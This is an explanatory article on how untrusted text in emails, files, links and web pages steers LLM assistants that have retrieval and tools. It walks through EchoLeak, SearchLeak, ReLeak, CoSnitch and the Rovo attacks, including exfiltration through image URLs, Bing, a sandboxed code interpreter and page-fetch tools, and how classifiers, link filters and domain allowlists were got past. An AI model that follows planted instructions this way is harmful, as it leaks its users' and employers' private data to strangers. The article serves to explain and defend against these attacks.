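# How untrusted text can steer language model assistants that have retrieval and tools

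## What changes when a chat model is given documents and tools

A large language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the simplest chat products, a person types a question and reads the model's reply. Starting in early 2023, software companies connected the same models to search engines, mailboxes and document stores, and wrote programs that let a model's output send a message, change a record or run code. An *assistant* is a model together with the software that gives it documents and carries out its requests. Much of the industry calls this an "agent".

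An assistant reads a lot of text that its user didn't write, such as incoming mail, shared files, web pages and the notes customers leave in forms. Some of it is *untrusted text*, meaning text by people who have no authority to direct the assistant. A model may still follow an instruction it finds there, and security researchers call this prompt injection when someone planted the instruction on purpose. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software weaknesses, put prompt injection first among the risks of language model applications in August 2026, for the third year running, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

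### The loop

Suppose an employee writes: "When does our contract with the haulage firm run out? Let Paul know." The assistant goes through roughly these steps.

1. The software assembles a *context*, which is all the text the model receives for one answer. It starts with the developer's instructions, which describe the assistant's job and list the functions it may ask for, and continues with the employee's request.
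2. The software searches the company's documents for passages that match the request. This is *retrieval*. In some products it happens before the model runs at all, and in others the model asks for the search.
3. The software copies the best matches into the context, alongside the instructions and the request.
4. The model processes the whole and produces more text. That text may be a reply to the employee. It may also be a *tool call*, a short structured block that names a function (a *tool*), such as sending mail, and fills in the arguments: here Paul's address and a sentence about the contract.
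5. The software recognises the block and extracts the name and the arguments.
6. The software runs the function with somebody's permissions. Usually these are the employee's. Sometimes they belong to a service account that the developer set up, and such an account may reach further than any one employee can.
7. The software adds the result to the context and runs the model again, until the model produces an ordinary reply instead of a call.

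Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." What a misled model can do therefore depends on which of its requests the surrounding software carries out.

A little notation helps to keep track. Write D for the developer's instructions, U for the user's request and R for whatever retrieval brings in. The first context is

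C₀ = D + U + R,

where the plus sign only means putting one text after another. If the model then makes a tool call a, and the software gets back a result o, the next context is

C₁ = C₀ + a + o,

and so on round the loop. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClawGuard*, a proposal for software that checks tool calls before they run, write the loop in much the same form. They find the weakness in the second line: the software adds o to the history without checking what it contains.

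Two sets describe how exposed an assistant is: W, the people who can write any part of its context, and E, the effects its output can have. W leaves out the developer, who writes D in every system. In a standalone chat system, W contains only the user and E contains only text on the user's own screen, so a user who gets the system to print nonsense usually affects no one else.

Retrieval enlarges W to include everyone who can get a document into the store. It also expands the data in reach from what the user types to whatever the search can find. Tools enlarge E, and many also enlarge W because their results go back into the context. A web search, for instance, can bring in text from anyone with a website. Even D can have outside authors. Zhao and colleagues point out that a third-party tool comes with a description written by its supplier, which the model receives before anyone has used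 the tool.

E also includes more than a list of tools suggests. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants a summary of an invoice that contains an instruction to pay it. Paying would be a new action, but an instruction can also leave the action unchanged and alter only its arguments, such as the account a payment goes to, or the wording of the reply. Where the software keeps notes between sessions, an instruction may be written to change those notes, and they may continue to affect the assistant after the original document is deleted.

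### One assistant, connection by connection

Marta is a hypothetical employee who buys parts for a manufacturer, and the figures in this example are invented. Her assistant can search the 40,000 files she has permission to open. About 600 colleagues wrote most of them, and the rest are quotations and invoices from 300 people at supplier firms. Anyone can send her email. The assistant also has three tools, which send email from her account, edit supplier records and book meetings. The company turns these features on one at a time.

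| Connection added | W: who can write into the context | Data in reach | E: what the output can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (chat only) | Marta | What she types | Put text on her screen |
| File search | Marta, 600 colleagues, 300 people at suppliers | Adds 40,000 files | As before |
| Incoming mail | Adds anyone who has her address | Adds her mailbox | As before |
| Tool: send mail | As before | As before | Adds messages to anyone, in her name |
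| Tool: edit supplier records | As before | Adds supplier records | Adds changes to addresses and bank details |
| Tool: book meetings | As before | Adds colleagues' calendars | Adds calendar entries and invitations |

With file search alone and no mailbox, there are 901 possible writers and one kind of effect they might cause. The three tools bring the kinds of effect to four, which makes 3,604 pairs of a writer and an effect. Connecting the mailbox removes any limit on the number of writers, and a stranger might then cause a change to a supplier's bank details. Nobody at the company decided to allow that; one administrator correctly thought it would be useful for the assistant to read mail, and another correctly thought it would be useful for Marta to update records by asking.

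Any of the 40,000 files might leak, even though the model reads only a few at once. If the software inserts the ten best matches per question, at most ten files, or 0.025 percent, are in the context. But the model can ask for further searches, so text in one file can lead it to the others. The author of a supplier's quotation can also roughly predict when the model will read it, because it will rank high when Marta asks about that supplier.

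### Why plain text works as a control channel

An ordinary script could do some of Marta's work. It could wait for mail with an invoice attached, then copy the invoice number and amount into a ledger. If the message gives a false amount, the script will record it, but no sentence in the message can make the script mail the ledger to somebody, because the programmer fixed the list of commands beforehand. An assistant instead relies on what Anthropic describes as "a language model choosing which function to call based on the conversation". That conversation includes the supplier's message, so the message can influence which function the model calls.

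Conventional software has had a related problem with SQL, the language programs use to query databases. A careless programmer can build a query by pasting a visitor's input into the middle of a command, which lets a visitor type text that the database will execute. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command and the input separately, and the database engine never interprets the input as a command.

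Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named prompt injection after SQL injection and hoped it could be fixed the same way, by passing the instruction in one parameter and the data in others. A reader soon pointed out that one GPT-3 model already accepted instructions and data separately and was still vulnerable. By April 2023, Willison had added a note that this fix looked extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, on the architecture then in use.

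In the input format of OpenAI's gpt-oss models (OpenAI, 2025), every message has one of five roles (system, developer, user, assistant, tool). The software joins all the messages into one sequence of tokens, with special tokens marking where each message begins and which role it has. If instructions conflict, the model is supposed to prefer the role that comes earlier in that list, so tool output has the lowest priority. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) gives a simpler version of this order, in which system instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank anything in third-party content.

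Developers train models to respect labels in their input, but this learned behavior can fail on an unfamiliar case in a way that a database engine's parsing rule does not. The labels are tokens in the same sequence as the text they mark, and the model computes its next token from the whole sequence. In an ordinary model, as *ASIDE* (2025) explains, a word has the same embedding (the list of numbers that represents it) whether it occurs in an instruction or in data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C concludes that current models "do not enforce a security boundary" between instructions and data. Researchers disagree about whether such a boundary is possible; *ASIDE* is one attempt to build it.

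A rule to ignore every instruction in a retrieved document would not work either. Marta's colleague leaves a note in a shared folder saying to use the new order template from now on, and Marta wants her assistant to take that note into account. The company paid for the assistant in large part because it can pick up guidance from documents written in plain language.

### Direct and indirect injection

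The survey *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) classifies prompt injection by who the attacker is. In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who writes U. In *indirect* prompt injection, the attacker supplies material that the assistant will process, and so writes part of R or of some later result o without talking to the assistant. D and U remain as the developer and the user intended. *On Task, Off Track* models the indirect case by adding an instruction at one place in a document and leaving the rest unchanged. The document that carries the instruction can be genuine, such as a real invoice.

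Definitions of "prompt injection" vary. Willison uses the term only for attacks that exploit the mixing of trusted and untrusted text, and calls it jailbreaking when a user gets a model to break its rules. OWASP's definition, as Infosecurity Magazine reports it, also covers a legitimate user's input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. Willison complains that developers who confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking conclude that the only risk is embarrassment to the model's vendor, and stop reading about the problem.

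Preamble, an AI safety company, privately reported the weakness to OpenAI on 3 May 2022 and made its report public on 22 September in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Others had found it by then. On 11 September, Riley Goodside posted examples in which a text submitted for translation overrode the instruction to translate it, and Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" the next day. On 15 September, a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work. For this bot, W was everyone on Twitter and E was public posts in the company's name, and strangers soon got it to announce the overthrow of the president.

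All of these attackers addressed the system themselves. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks in which the attacker instead plants text where the system will read it. The researchers built a mock assistant on OpenAI models, including GPT-4, with tools for searching the web, reading the open web page, fetching URLs, reading and sending email, looking up contacts and keeping notes. In one demonstration, a message in the mock mailbox acted as a computer worm written in plain English. It led the assistant to send the same text to people in the address book, where other assistants might read it. In another, the assistant saved part of the planted text to its notes. After the researchers reset it, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to look at its notes, which brought back the planted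 behaviour.

The same team tested two real products. Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, could read the page a user had open in the browser, and text on that page could steer it even when a human reader could not see the text. Bing Chat had few tools, but its replies could contain links and its searches sent queries to outside sites, so E was larger than the list of tools suggested. Microsoft had already added a filter that ended the session when a user typed certain known manipulations. The filter did not stop the same kind of text when it came from a web page, so in the notation above it covered U but not R. The results were weaker with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers. Planted text could influence its suggestions, but much less so inside larger projects.

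The team prepared the content and selected the examples for these demonstrations, and reported no success rates, though later studies have measured them. The demonstrations do show that an outside writer can cause real effects, in several cases through functions that a developer would have considered harmless, such as search and note-taking.

### The confused deputy

Computer security called this arrangement a "confused deputy" long before language models. Hardy (1988) illustrated it with what he called a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Its compiler, the program that translates source code for the machine, kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the company had given it permission to write there. A customer who ran the compiler could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer named the company's billing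 file, which was in the compiler's directory. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the billing records.

A *confused deputy* is a program induced to use its authority by someone who lacks that authority. Hardy's compiler had one authority from the company and another from the customer, and it had no way to specify which one to use for each file. Hardy noted that the code for writing the output was correct when it was written and became wrong when the company gave the compiler an extra permission. Connecting a new tool to an assistant that already reads outside mail can likewise make a previously safe design unsafe.

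For Marta's assistant, the two masters are Marta and whoever wrote the text it reads. When a stranger's message leads the assistant to change a supplier record, every permission check succeeds, because the assistant acts as Marta and Marta may change supplier records. The checks establish which account the request came through but can't determine who originated it.

Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, a kind of key that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. A customer would pass the compiler a key instead of a name, so the compiler would no longer have to guess whose authority to use, and nobody can pass on a key they do not have. This works because the customer's input arrives in a known slot, so the program can tell it apart from everything else. An assistant's context has no such slots that the model has to respect, and a tool call does not reliably show which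 sentence prompted it. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and argues for limiting what they can do.

### Three ingredients for theft

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offers a test that people without security training can apply. An assistant is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and an *outbound channel*, which is any route by which data can leave. The outbound channel is the easiest of the three to overlook. It can be a message, an image that the chat window loads from a web address, or a link that the user clicks. Images and links can leak data because the web address can contain it, and the server receives that address.

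Marta's assistant had two of the ingredients as soon as the company connected the files, because the files are private and outsiders wrote some of them. The mail tool supplies the third. But if her chat window displays images from the web, the third ingredient was there from the start, and "put text on her screen" understated E.

Willison lists fourteen products in which researchers had found such a hole between April 2023 and February 2025, among them ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Amazon Q, with three more in the weeks before he wrote. The vendors fixed almost all of the holes promptly, usually by closing the outbound channel. This removed an item from E but left the model as likely as before to follow the planted text. The repair is sound for one product but does little for users who combine tools themselves, which the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for plugging tools into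 assistants, makes easy. A single connector for the code-hosting site GitHub had all three ingredients, since it could read public comments, read private code and publish.

Willison's test covers only data theft. An assistant can pass it and still let an attacker change a supplier's bank details, so that payments go to the wrong people. This attack requires only untrusted text and the record-editing tool, not private data or a way to get data out.

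### Wrong actions without an attacker

The missing boundary can also cause trouble when nobody is attacking. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies assistants that operate a computer through its screen, with no attacker involved. In its leading example, a user wants a login with limited rights on a server. The request is slightly ambiguous, and the assistant turns on password login for the entire machine, which weakens the security of every account. The team wrote software that kept rewording harmless tasks, within limits meant to keep them realistic, until the assistant did something harmful. With Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2025, the software succeeded for up to 72.5 percent of its starting points in operating-system tasks. Because the software was searching for failures, that figure doesn't measure how often they happen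 in daily use, but it does suggest that harmful readings of innocent requests are not hard to find.

In that study the user's own request was ambiguous, but retrieved text can be ambiguous in the same way. Say a supplier writes to Marta's company, truthfully, that it has changed banks, and asks the company to update its records. The supplier expects the accounts department to call back and confirm, as it always has. Marta tells her assistant to deal with the morning's mail, and the assistant updates the record without anyone calling the supplier. A filter that looks for hostile text would find none in that message. If the software required Marta's approval for any change to bank details, she would have a chance to stop the update, and the same rule would cover a forged letter.

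## Microsoft 365 Copilot, which reads outside email alongside private files

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant that Microsoft sells to companies for use with Word, Outlook, Teams and its other office software. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of a flaw in the product, reports that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024.

Copilot searches with the permissions of whoever is asking. For an employee like Marta, it can search her mailbox and calendar, her own files in OneDrive, and every document she can open in SharePoint, the company's shared file store. It is not supposed to open a file that she could not open herself. This rule protects her colleagues' data from her, but it doesn't restrict who wrote the emails and documents she can open.

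Anyone can email an employee. In a conventional mail program, a stranger's message usually does little until someone opens it, but Copilot can retrieve messages that no one has opened. Training staff to be careful about what they open doesn't prevent this. If an employee asks for a summary of this morning's mail, the request includes any messages from strangers. A question about a project can also retrieve outside email along with internal files, because the search selects whatever matches the question. Copilot may then put a stranger's text and the company's confidential files into the same context.

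### EchoLeak

In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, found that a stranger could use this arrangement to steal data, and privately told Microsoft. The team named the flaw EchoLeak. Its number in the public catalogue of software flaws is CVE-2025-32711, and its severity score is 9.3 out of 10. The attacker needed no account at the company and never addressed Copilot directly. The theft went through these components:

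1. A stranger sends an employee an email. It is plain text with no attachment, so ordinary mail security has little reason to stop it.
2. Some time later, the employee asks Copilot an everyday work question.
3. Copilot's retrieval finds the email and adds it to the context, along with internal material.
4. The model follows instructions in the email and writes an answer that has private data inside the web address of an image.
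5. The employee's program displays the answer and requests the image. The request takes the data to the attacker's server.

Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot could not send email on its own. Data could leave through the window that displayed its answers, which loaded images as a web page does. The window requested an image as soon as the answer appeared, before the employee had time to read it, and she might notice only a picture that failed to load.

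The attack was *zero-click*, meaning that the victim only had to use the assistant as usual. SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) describes it as the first known AI vulnerability of that kind. Aim's own report, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), also presents it as a new technique, an "LLM Scope Violation", which might turn up in other assistants built on retrieval. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, all with the three ingredients of his lethal trifecta. Both descriptions are fair, since EchoLeak sent data out through a web address, as earlier attacks had, but was new in needing no click.

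Microsoft partly fixed the flaw in April 2025 and finished the fix in May, on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim Labs and Microsoft disclosed the flaw publicly on 11 June. Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had used it against a customer. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production system, but the only people known to have done so were the researchers who reported it.

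### The layers that failed

Microsoft had defended Copilot in layers, so that a later safeguard could stop what an earlier one missed. Reddy and Gujral describe three safeguards that failed against EchoLeak. The first was a classifier, a program that had learned from examples to tell hostile text from harmless text. It checked incoming text for this type of attack, which Microsoft calls a cross-prompt injection attempt, or XPIA. The second was a filter meant to remove links to outside sites from Copilot's answers. The third was a list of permitted domains, which limited the sites from which the employee's browser could load images.

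Of these, only the classifier relies on learned judgement. The link filter and the domain list are *deterministic safeguards*, rules that ordinary code enforces the same way every time. Such rules are often easier to reason about, but a rule that omits a case will miss it every time.

Readers can also easily overrate the combined protection of several layers. Suppose that each of three layers stops nine hostile messages in ten (the figures are invented), and that a message which passes one layer is no more likely to pass the next. Then one message in a thousand gets through (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). This calculation holds for an attacker who writes messages without testing them. An attacker who can test messages on a similar system can work on one layer at a time, keep whatever succeeds, and may then have a message that passes all three on most attempts. In Reddy and Gujral's timeline, Aim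 Labs first got past the classifier and the link filter, then looked for a way to make the attack work without a click.

After EchoLeak, Microsoft began to strip certain links and images from outside content before the model receives it. Its patches also reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications in some settings. Reddy and Gujral would go further and keep outside mail separate from internal documents in the context. One way is to put markers around the outside text and tell the model never to follow instructions between them, but this still depends on the model following that rule. Never putting outside mail and internal files in the same context would avoid that dependence, but it would take away much of what companies buy Copilot for. Copilot could no longer tell Marta whether a supplier's new quotation was higher than the price in last year's contract.

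### SearchLeak

In 2026 the security company Varonis reported a series of flaws that attackers could exploit with one click from the user. The first, called Reprompt, was in the consumer version of Copilot. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reported in January that a click on a link let an attacker take the user's name, location and details from past chats, and that the attack kept running after the user closed the chat.

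Varonis then tried the same kind of entry on the search function of the business product. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), published on 15 June, describes the researchers' surprise that it worked there too, given the extra safeguards that business customers are supposed to have. Tools that check for suspicious addresses had no reason to block the link, because it led to a genuine Microsoft page. Copilot took text in the link as a request, as if the employee had typed it. In the notation of the previous section, the attacker wrote U (the user's request) rather than R (the retrieved material), so a safeguard that inspects only incoming mail would have had nothing to inspect.

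Copilot then searched with the employee's full permissions and produced an answer that contained an image. When the browser displayed the answer, the data left through Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which was on the list of permitted domains. A safeguard meant to make the answer harmless also failed. The exposed data included emailed security codes for logging in to other services, so a thief might also have gotten into accounts unrelated to Copilot.

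Varonis points out that two of the weaknesses in this chain were of types web developers have known for years, and that every link in the chain was necessary. If any one safeguard had held, the theft would have failed. That is a reason to keep adding layers, even though attackers can work through them one by one.

Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical and fixed it before Varonis published its findings. The numerical scores were lower than that rating suggests, at 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). These scores are at best a rough guide to which flaw in this section was the most dangerous.

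### Stored memory

Some assistants keep a *memory*, a set of notes about the user that the software adds to the context of later conversations. If M stands for those notes, the first context of a new conversation becomes

C₀ = D + M + U + R.

The mock assistant that Greshake and colleagues built retrieved its planted notes only when the user asked for them. Here, the saved notes M are in the context from the start of every conversation, so the set W includes everyone who has ever gotten a note saved.

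Varonis found a route of this sort in Copilot Personal, Microsoft's free consumer assistant, and named it CoSnitch. Kantra (2026) reports in *Microsoft patches a Copilot flaw that let one click steal your data* that one click could give an attacker access to a user's email, calendar and chat history. The attacker could also plant instructions in the assistant's memory that remained after the user changed passwords or switched devices. Varonis told Microsoft about the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft released the final fix on 18 August 2026. Varonis found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw, according to Notebookcheck's *Microsoft Copilot revealed its own flaw, one link read your inbox* (2026).

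In a conference talk, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that untrusted text could write a false or hostile entry into Microsoft 365 Copilot's long-term memory, and that data could leak through a preview of web content in the chat window. He wrote up the talk in Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*. According to a summary on the programming site daily.dev, one successful attack could let an outsider take data from any later conversation. Rehberger reported the flaws to Microsoft in 2025, and Microsoft fixed them in early 2026.

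Fixing the software does not necessarily remove a note that somebody planted earlier. Sri Lanka CERT's alert, *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)*, therefore advises users to check the stored entries from time to time, delete any they don't recognise, and disconnect applications they no longer need. Reviewing the list is easy enough, but users have to know it exists and be able to tell a planted preference from one the assistant picked up legitimately. An assistant that asked before saving each note would let users catch some planted entries earlier, but it would also interrupt them more often.

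### ReLeak

*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes three more zero-click attacks that extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. The team that had found EchoLeak published it on 3 December 2026, a year and a half after disclosing EchoLeak. The team came from Aim Security, which Cato Networks bought in September 2025, and now works as Cato AI Labs. Like EchoLeak, all three attacks began with an email that nobody needed to open and an employee's ordinary question, but each got the data out through a different component.

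In one attack, Copilot put confidential data into the address of an image in its answer. The browser loaded the image when it displayed the answer, and Bing passed the data to an outside server. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, identifies the vulnerability as CVE-2026-124115.

Another attack used files (CVE-2026-124132). Copilot can create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF documents and save them in the company's storage. The saved document contained a link with confidential data in it, and the data leaked when Microsoft's own background software processed the file. In the researchers' tests, this happened one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, whether or not anyone opened the document, according to the Russian news report *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026). An employee could therefore have missed the leak even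 if they had watched the whole conversation carefully.

The remaining route used a flaw (CVE-2026-78501) in Copilot's code interpreter, which runs small programs for jobs such as calculations in a *sandbox*, a closed environment that limits what a program can affect. Antipov writes that Microsoft guarantees in its documentation that no network traffic enters or leaves these sandboxes, but the researchers got past the restriction and sent data directly to an outside server. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, and its score rose from 7.4 to 8.6 on review. Customers can also give the code interpreter to agents they build with Microsoft's tools, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw extended to those agents.

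| Flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot | How the outside text got in | What the user did | Component that let data out | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | Asked an ordinary question | Image in a displayed answer | May 2025 |
| SearchLeak | Web link | Clicked the link | Image in a displayed answer, through Bing | Before 15 June 2026 |
| ReLeak, code interpreter | Email | Asked an ordinary question | Program running in the sandbox | 17 September 2026 |
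| ReLeak, saved files | Email | Asked an ordinary question | Background processing of a new document | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, images | Email | Asked an ordinary question | Image in a displayed answer, through Bing | 15 November 2026 |

The saved files and the code interpreter show why it is hard to list an assistant's outbound channels in advance. Saving a document to the employee's own storage became a way to send data out, though it doesn't look like one, because other Microsoft software processed the new file and made a request based on its contents. A browser's list of permitted domains doesn't block that request, because it comes from a server and never passes through the browser. Anyone drawing up the set E for Copilot would have to know what every other program does with Copilot's output.

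### Has the product become safer?

Faisal quotes Cato's conclusion that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. According to Cato, the underlying weakness is that Copilot still could not reliably tell untrusted content from legitimate instructions. Microsoft's protections against cross-prompt injection blocked none of the three attacks.

The same history can also be read as evidence that disclosure works. Aim Labs, Varonis, Rehberger and Cato all reported their findings to Microsoft first. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, SearchLeak and all three parts of ReLeak before the details were published, and it did so on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install the fixes. When customers run software themselves, a published flaw can remain open for months at companies that are slow to update. There is no known case of anyone using any of these flaws to steal from a customer.

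The absence of known attacks using EchoLeak or ReLeak is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. A victim of EchoLeak would have seen at most a broken image, so victims were unlikely to come forward. Microsoft, which runs Copilot, reported that it had no evidence that EchoLeak had been used. The statement about ReLeak comes from Cato, which does not run Copilot and can report only what it has learned.

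The repairs also took time, and anyone else who found the same routes in the meantime could have used them. Cato reported the ReLeak flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026, so the code interpreter route stayed open for 28 to 50 days after the report, and the Bing route for 87 to 109. EchoLeak took about four months to fix and CoSnitch eight.

Cato's complaint should also be discounted somewhat, because the company sells protection for AI systems and a pessimistic account of Microsoft's built-in defences is good for its business. More importantly, a list of successful attacks does not show how many attempts failed. Antipov reports that Cato's researchers had AI agents write test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. If searching for flaws takes less effort, researchers may find more of them even in a product that is becoming harder to attack.

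The return of Bing as a way to leak data is harder to excuse. Varonis described a leak through Bing on 15 June 2026, after Microsoft had fixed it. At least six weeks later, Cato reported flaws it had found, one of which sent data out through a similar channel, this time without the user having to click. Microsoft fixed that flaw in November. The first fix would probably have covered both leaks if it had addressed Bing as an outbound channel rather than one particular way of using it.

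Microsoft has shown that it can fix the attack routes people report, which benefits customers. Given the record, however, customers have much less reason to expect that Copilot's next feature won't open another route. A company deciding what to connect to Copilot should assume that a stranger's email may still influence the answers its employees get.

### Trouble without an attacker

Copilot can also expose data without any malicious email, usually because companies give far more people access to files than they intend. Someone shares a folder with the whole organisation to save time, or a project ends and its site stays open. Collab365's *SearchLeak pushes Copilot permission cleanup up the list* reports that such material often went unnoticed until someone searched for it, and that many small admin teams had put off cleaning it up until after they introduced Copilot.

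Suppose that 60 of the 40,000 files Marta can open are pay records, because someone in the personnel department shared the wrong folder years ago. She doesn't know they are there. One day she asks her assistant what the company spends on night shifts at the warehouse. The pay records match the question well, so the assistant retrieves them, and its answer mentions what two of her colleagues earn. Marta asked a reasonable question, and the assistant used only files she had permission to open. Previously, someone would have had to come across the folder to see the pay records, but a search by topic can retrieve them for people who aren't looking for them.

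The same mistake makes an attack worse. EchoLeak and its successors could reach whatever the employee could, so an attacker could also have reached the 60 misplaced pay records that Marta had permission to open. Correcting permissions reduces what an injection can steal, though it doesn't stop the injection itself, and the company can do it without waiting for Microsoft.

Microsoft also lets companies keep Copilot away from files and messages that employees may open. An employee labels an email as confidential, and an administrator sets a rule that excludes anything with that label from Copilot's processing. This is a form of *data loss prevention* (DLP), which uses software rules to stop sensitive material from going where it shouldn't. In early 2026 the rule stopped working for some messages, and Copilot's chat summarised them. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails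 Despite DLP Safeguards* quotes Microsoft's notice to administrators: "Users' email messages with a confidential label applied are being incorrectly processed."

Customers began reporting the fault on 21 January. According to Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), Microsoft blamed a code error affecting items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders in notice CW1226324, dated 3 February. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February. Inboxes were not affected, though TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that a sent reply often contains the incoming messages it answers.

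The writer at Office 365 IT Pros tested the repaired rule with a labelled message about a made-up project. Copilot answered that it had found an internal reference to the project but could not disclose the content. The rule now protected the text, but the answer still revealed that such a message existed.

Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026) reports Microsoft's defence that nobody had seen information they weren't already authorised to see. That is probably true, since people generally have permission to read their own sent mail and drafts. But the article argues that this defence misses why organisations use confidentiality labels. The customers had also set a rule about what Copilot could process, and that rule had failed regardless of who read the summaries.

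The failure also weakened security, though no attacker was involved. A model cannot leak a message that never enters its context, so a working label would have protected the message from an attack like EchoLeak even if the model followed the attacker's instructions. Labelled mail in the two folders lacked that protection during those weeks.

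## Atlassian Rovo and Gemini Enterprise, where a tool for reading can also send

Many assistants have a tool that opens web pages. It is meant to read pages without changing anything on the sites it visits, but to read a page it must first send the page's address to the server that hosts it. The server receives the text after the site's name, which can run to a few hundred words, and normally records it in a log. When Marta's assistant looks up a valve in a supplier's online catalogue, the address may contain the part number, so the supplier can tell which part somebody is considering. If the address also contained the price that Marta's company paid last year, the supplier would learn that too.

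A tool for opening pages therefore adds to E a message to any server whose address the model writes. Like web search, it also adds everyone with a website to W. The tool thus supplies two parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, untrusted text and an outbound channel. The third is access to private data, which is usually why a company bought the assistant.

Programs other than the assistant can also open addresses. In EchoLeak, the employee's own program opened one when it displayed an image. TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* describes another case, which the security firm PromptArmor found in some combinations of assistants with Slack and Microsoft Teams. When the assistant posted a link in a chat, the messaging company's server opened it to prepare a preview, so data in the address leaked before anyone clicked. Blocking the assistant from opening outside addresses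 does not prevent the browser or the messaging server from opening them.

### Two attacks on Rovo

Atlassian sells Jira, where teams track tasks and faults as "tickets", and Confluence, where they write shared pages. Its assistant, Rovo, searches both. Through *connectors*, Rovo can also search other companies' products, such as Slack, Google Drive and SharePoint. In August 2026, two security firms published attacks in which Rovo collected a company's data and sent it out by opening a web address.

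PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, published on 5 August, describes an attack in which a user uploaded a document containing hidden instructions and asked Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo searched Jira and Confluence, as the task required. It then put the contents of tickets and pages into a URL on the attacker's server and opened it with its tool for retrieving web pages. The attacker read the contents in the server's log. Rovo did not ask for approval before opening the URL. A user who returned to the chat later would have seen some suggested ticket updates and no trace of the leak.

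PromptArmor calls this attack zero-click. The Hacker News (2026) objects that the victim still has to give Rovo the file and make a request. Requests and many uploads are part of ordinary use. EchoLeak also depended on the victim asking Copilot a question, but it needed no upload. PromptArmor says the hidden text could also come from a connector or a customer's support ticket, which would make the upload unnecessary, but its published example doesn't show this.

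The support ticket attack had a precedent. In June 2025, Willison described a demonstration by Cato against the server that connects outside AI tools to Atlassian's products. An outsider submitted a ticket, an employee's AI tool read it, and the tool used a function for updating tickets to put private data in the outsider's own ticket.

In the second attack, Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) reports, clicking a link opened Rovo with the attacker's text already in the chat, and Rovo carried it out as though the user had typed it. Nothing on the screen warned the user that the text came from outside. As in SearchLeak, the attacker wrote U, the user's request. Rovo then searched with the user's permissions, and ResearchAgent, a component that can browse the web through many steps on its own, sent the results to an outside site. SecurityWeek's *Critical One-Click Vulnerability in Atlassian’s Rovo AI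 Exposed Enterprise Data* reports that Varonis demonstrated the theft of Confluence pages, Jira tickets and SharePoint files containing personal data.

Both attacks worked within Atlassian's permission system, so an attacker could get anything the victim could open, but nothing else. For a senior employee with many connected products, that may be nearly all of the company's data.

### The web search setting

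One tool searches the web and returns a list of results, and a different tool can then open one of them. Atlassian gave administrators a setting that turned off web search for the whole organisation. PromptArmor reports that its attack still worked with web search off, because the setting did not remove the tool that opens results.

Few administrators would have guessed that Rovo could still contact any website after they turned off web search, and they had good reason to expect otherwise. In early 2026, Atlassian wrote in *Bring the power of the Web to your Rovo Agents*, an announcement about agents that customers build themselves, that if an administrator had disabled web search, "Agents will stay strictly internal." PromptArmor describes its attack as one on Rovo in general, so the announcement and the test may not concern exactly the same feature.

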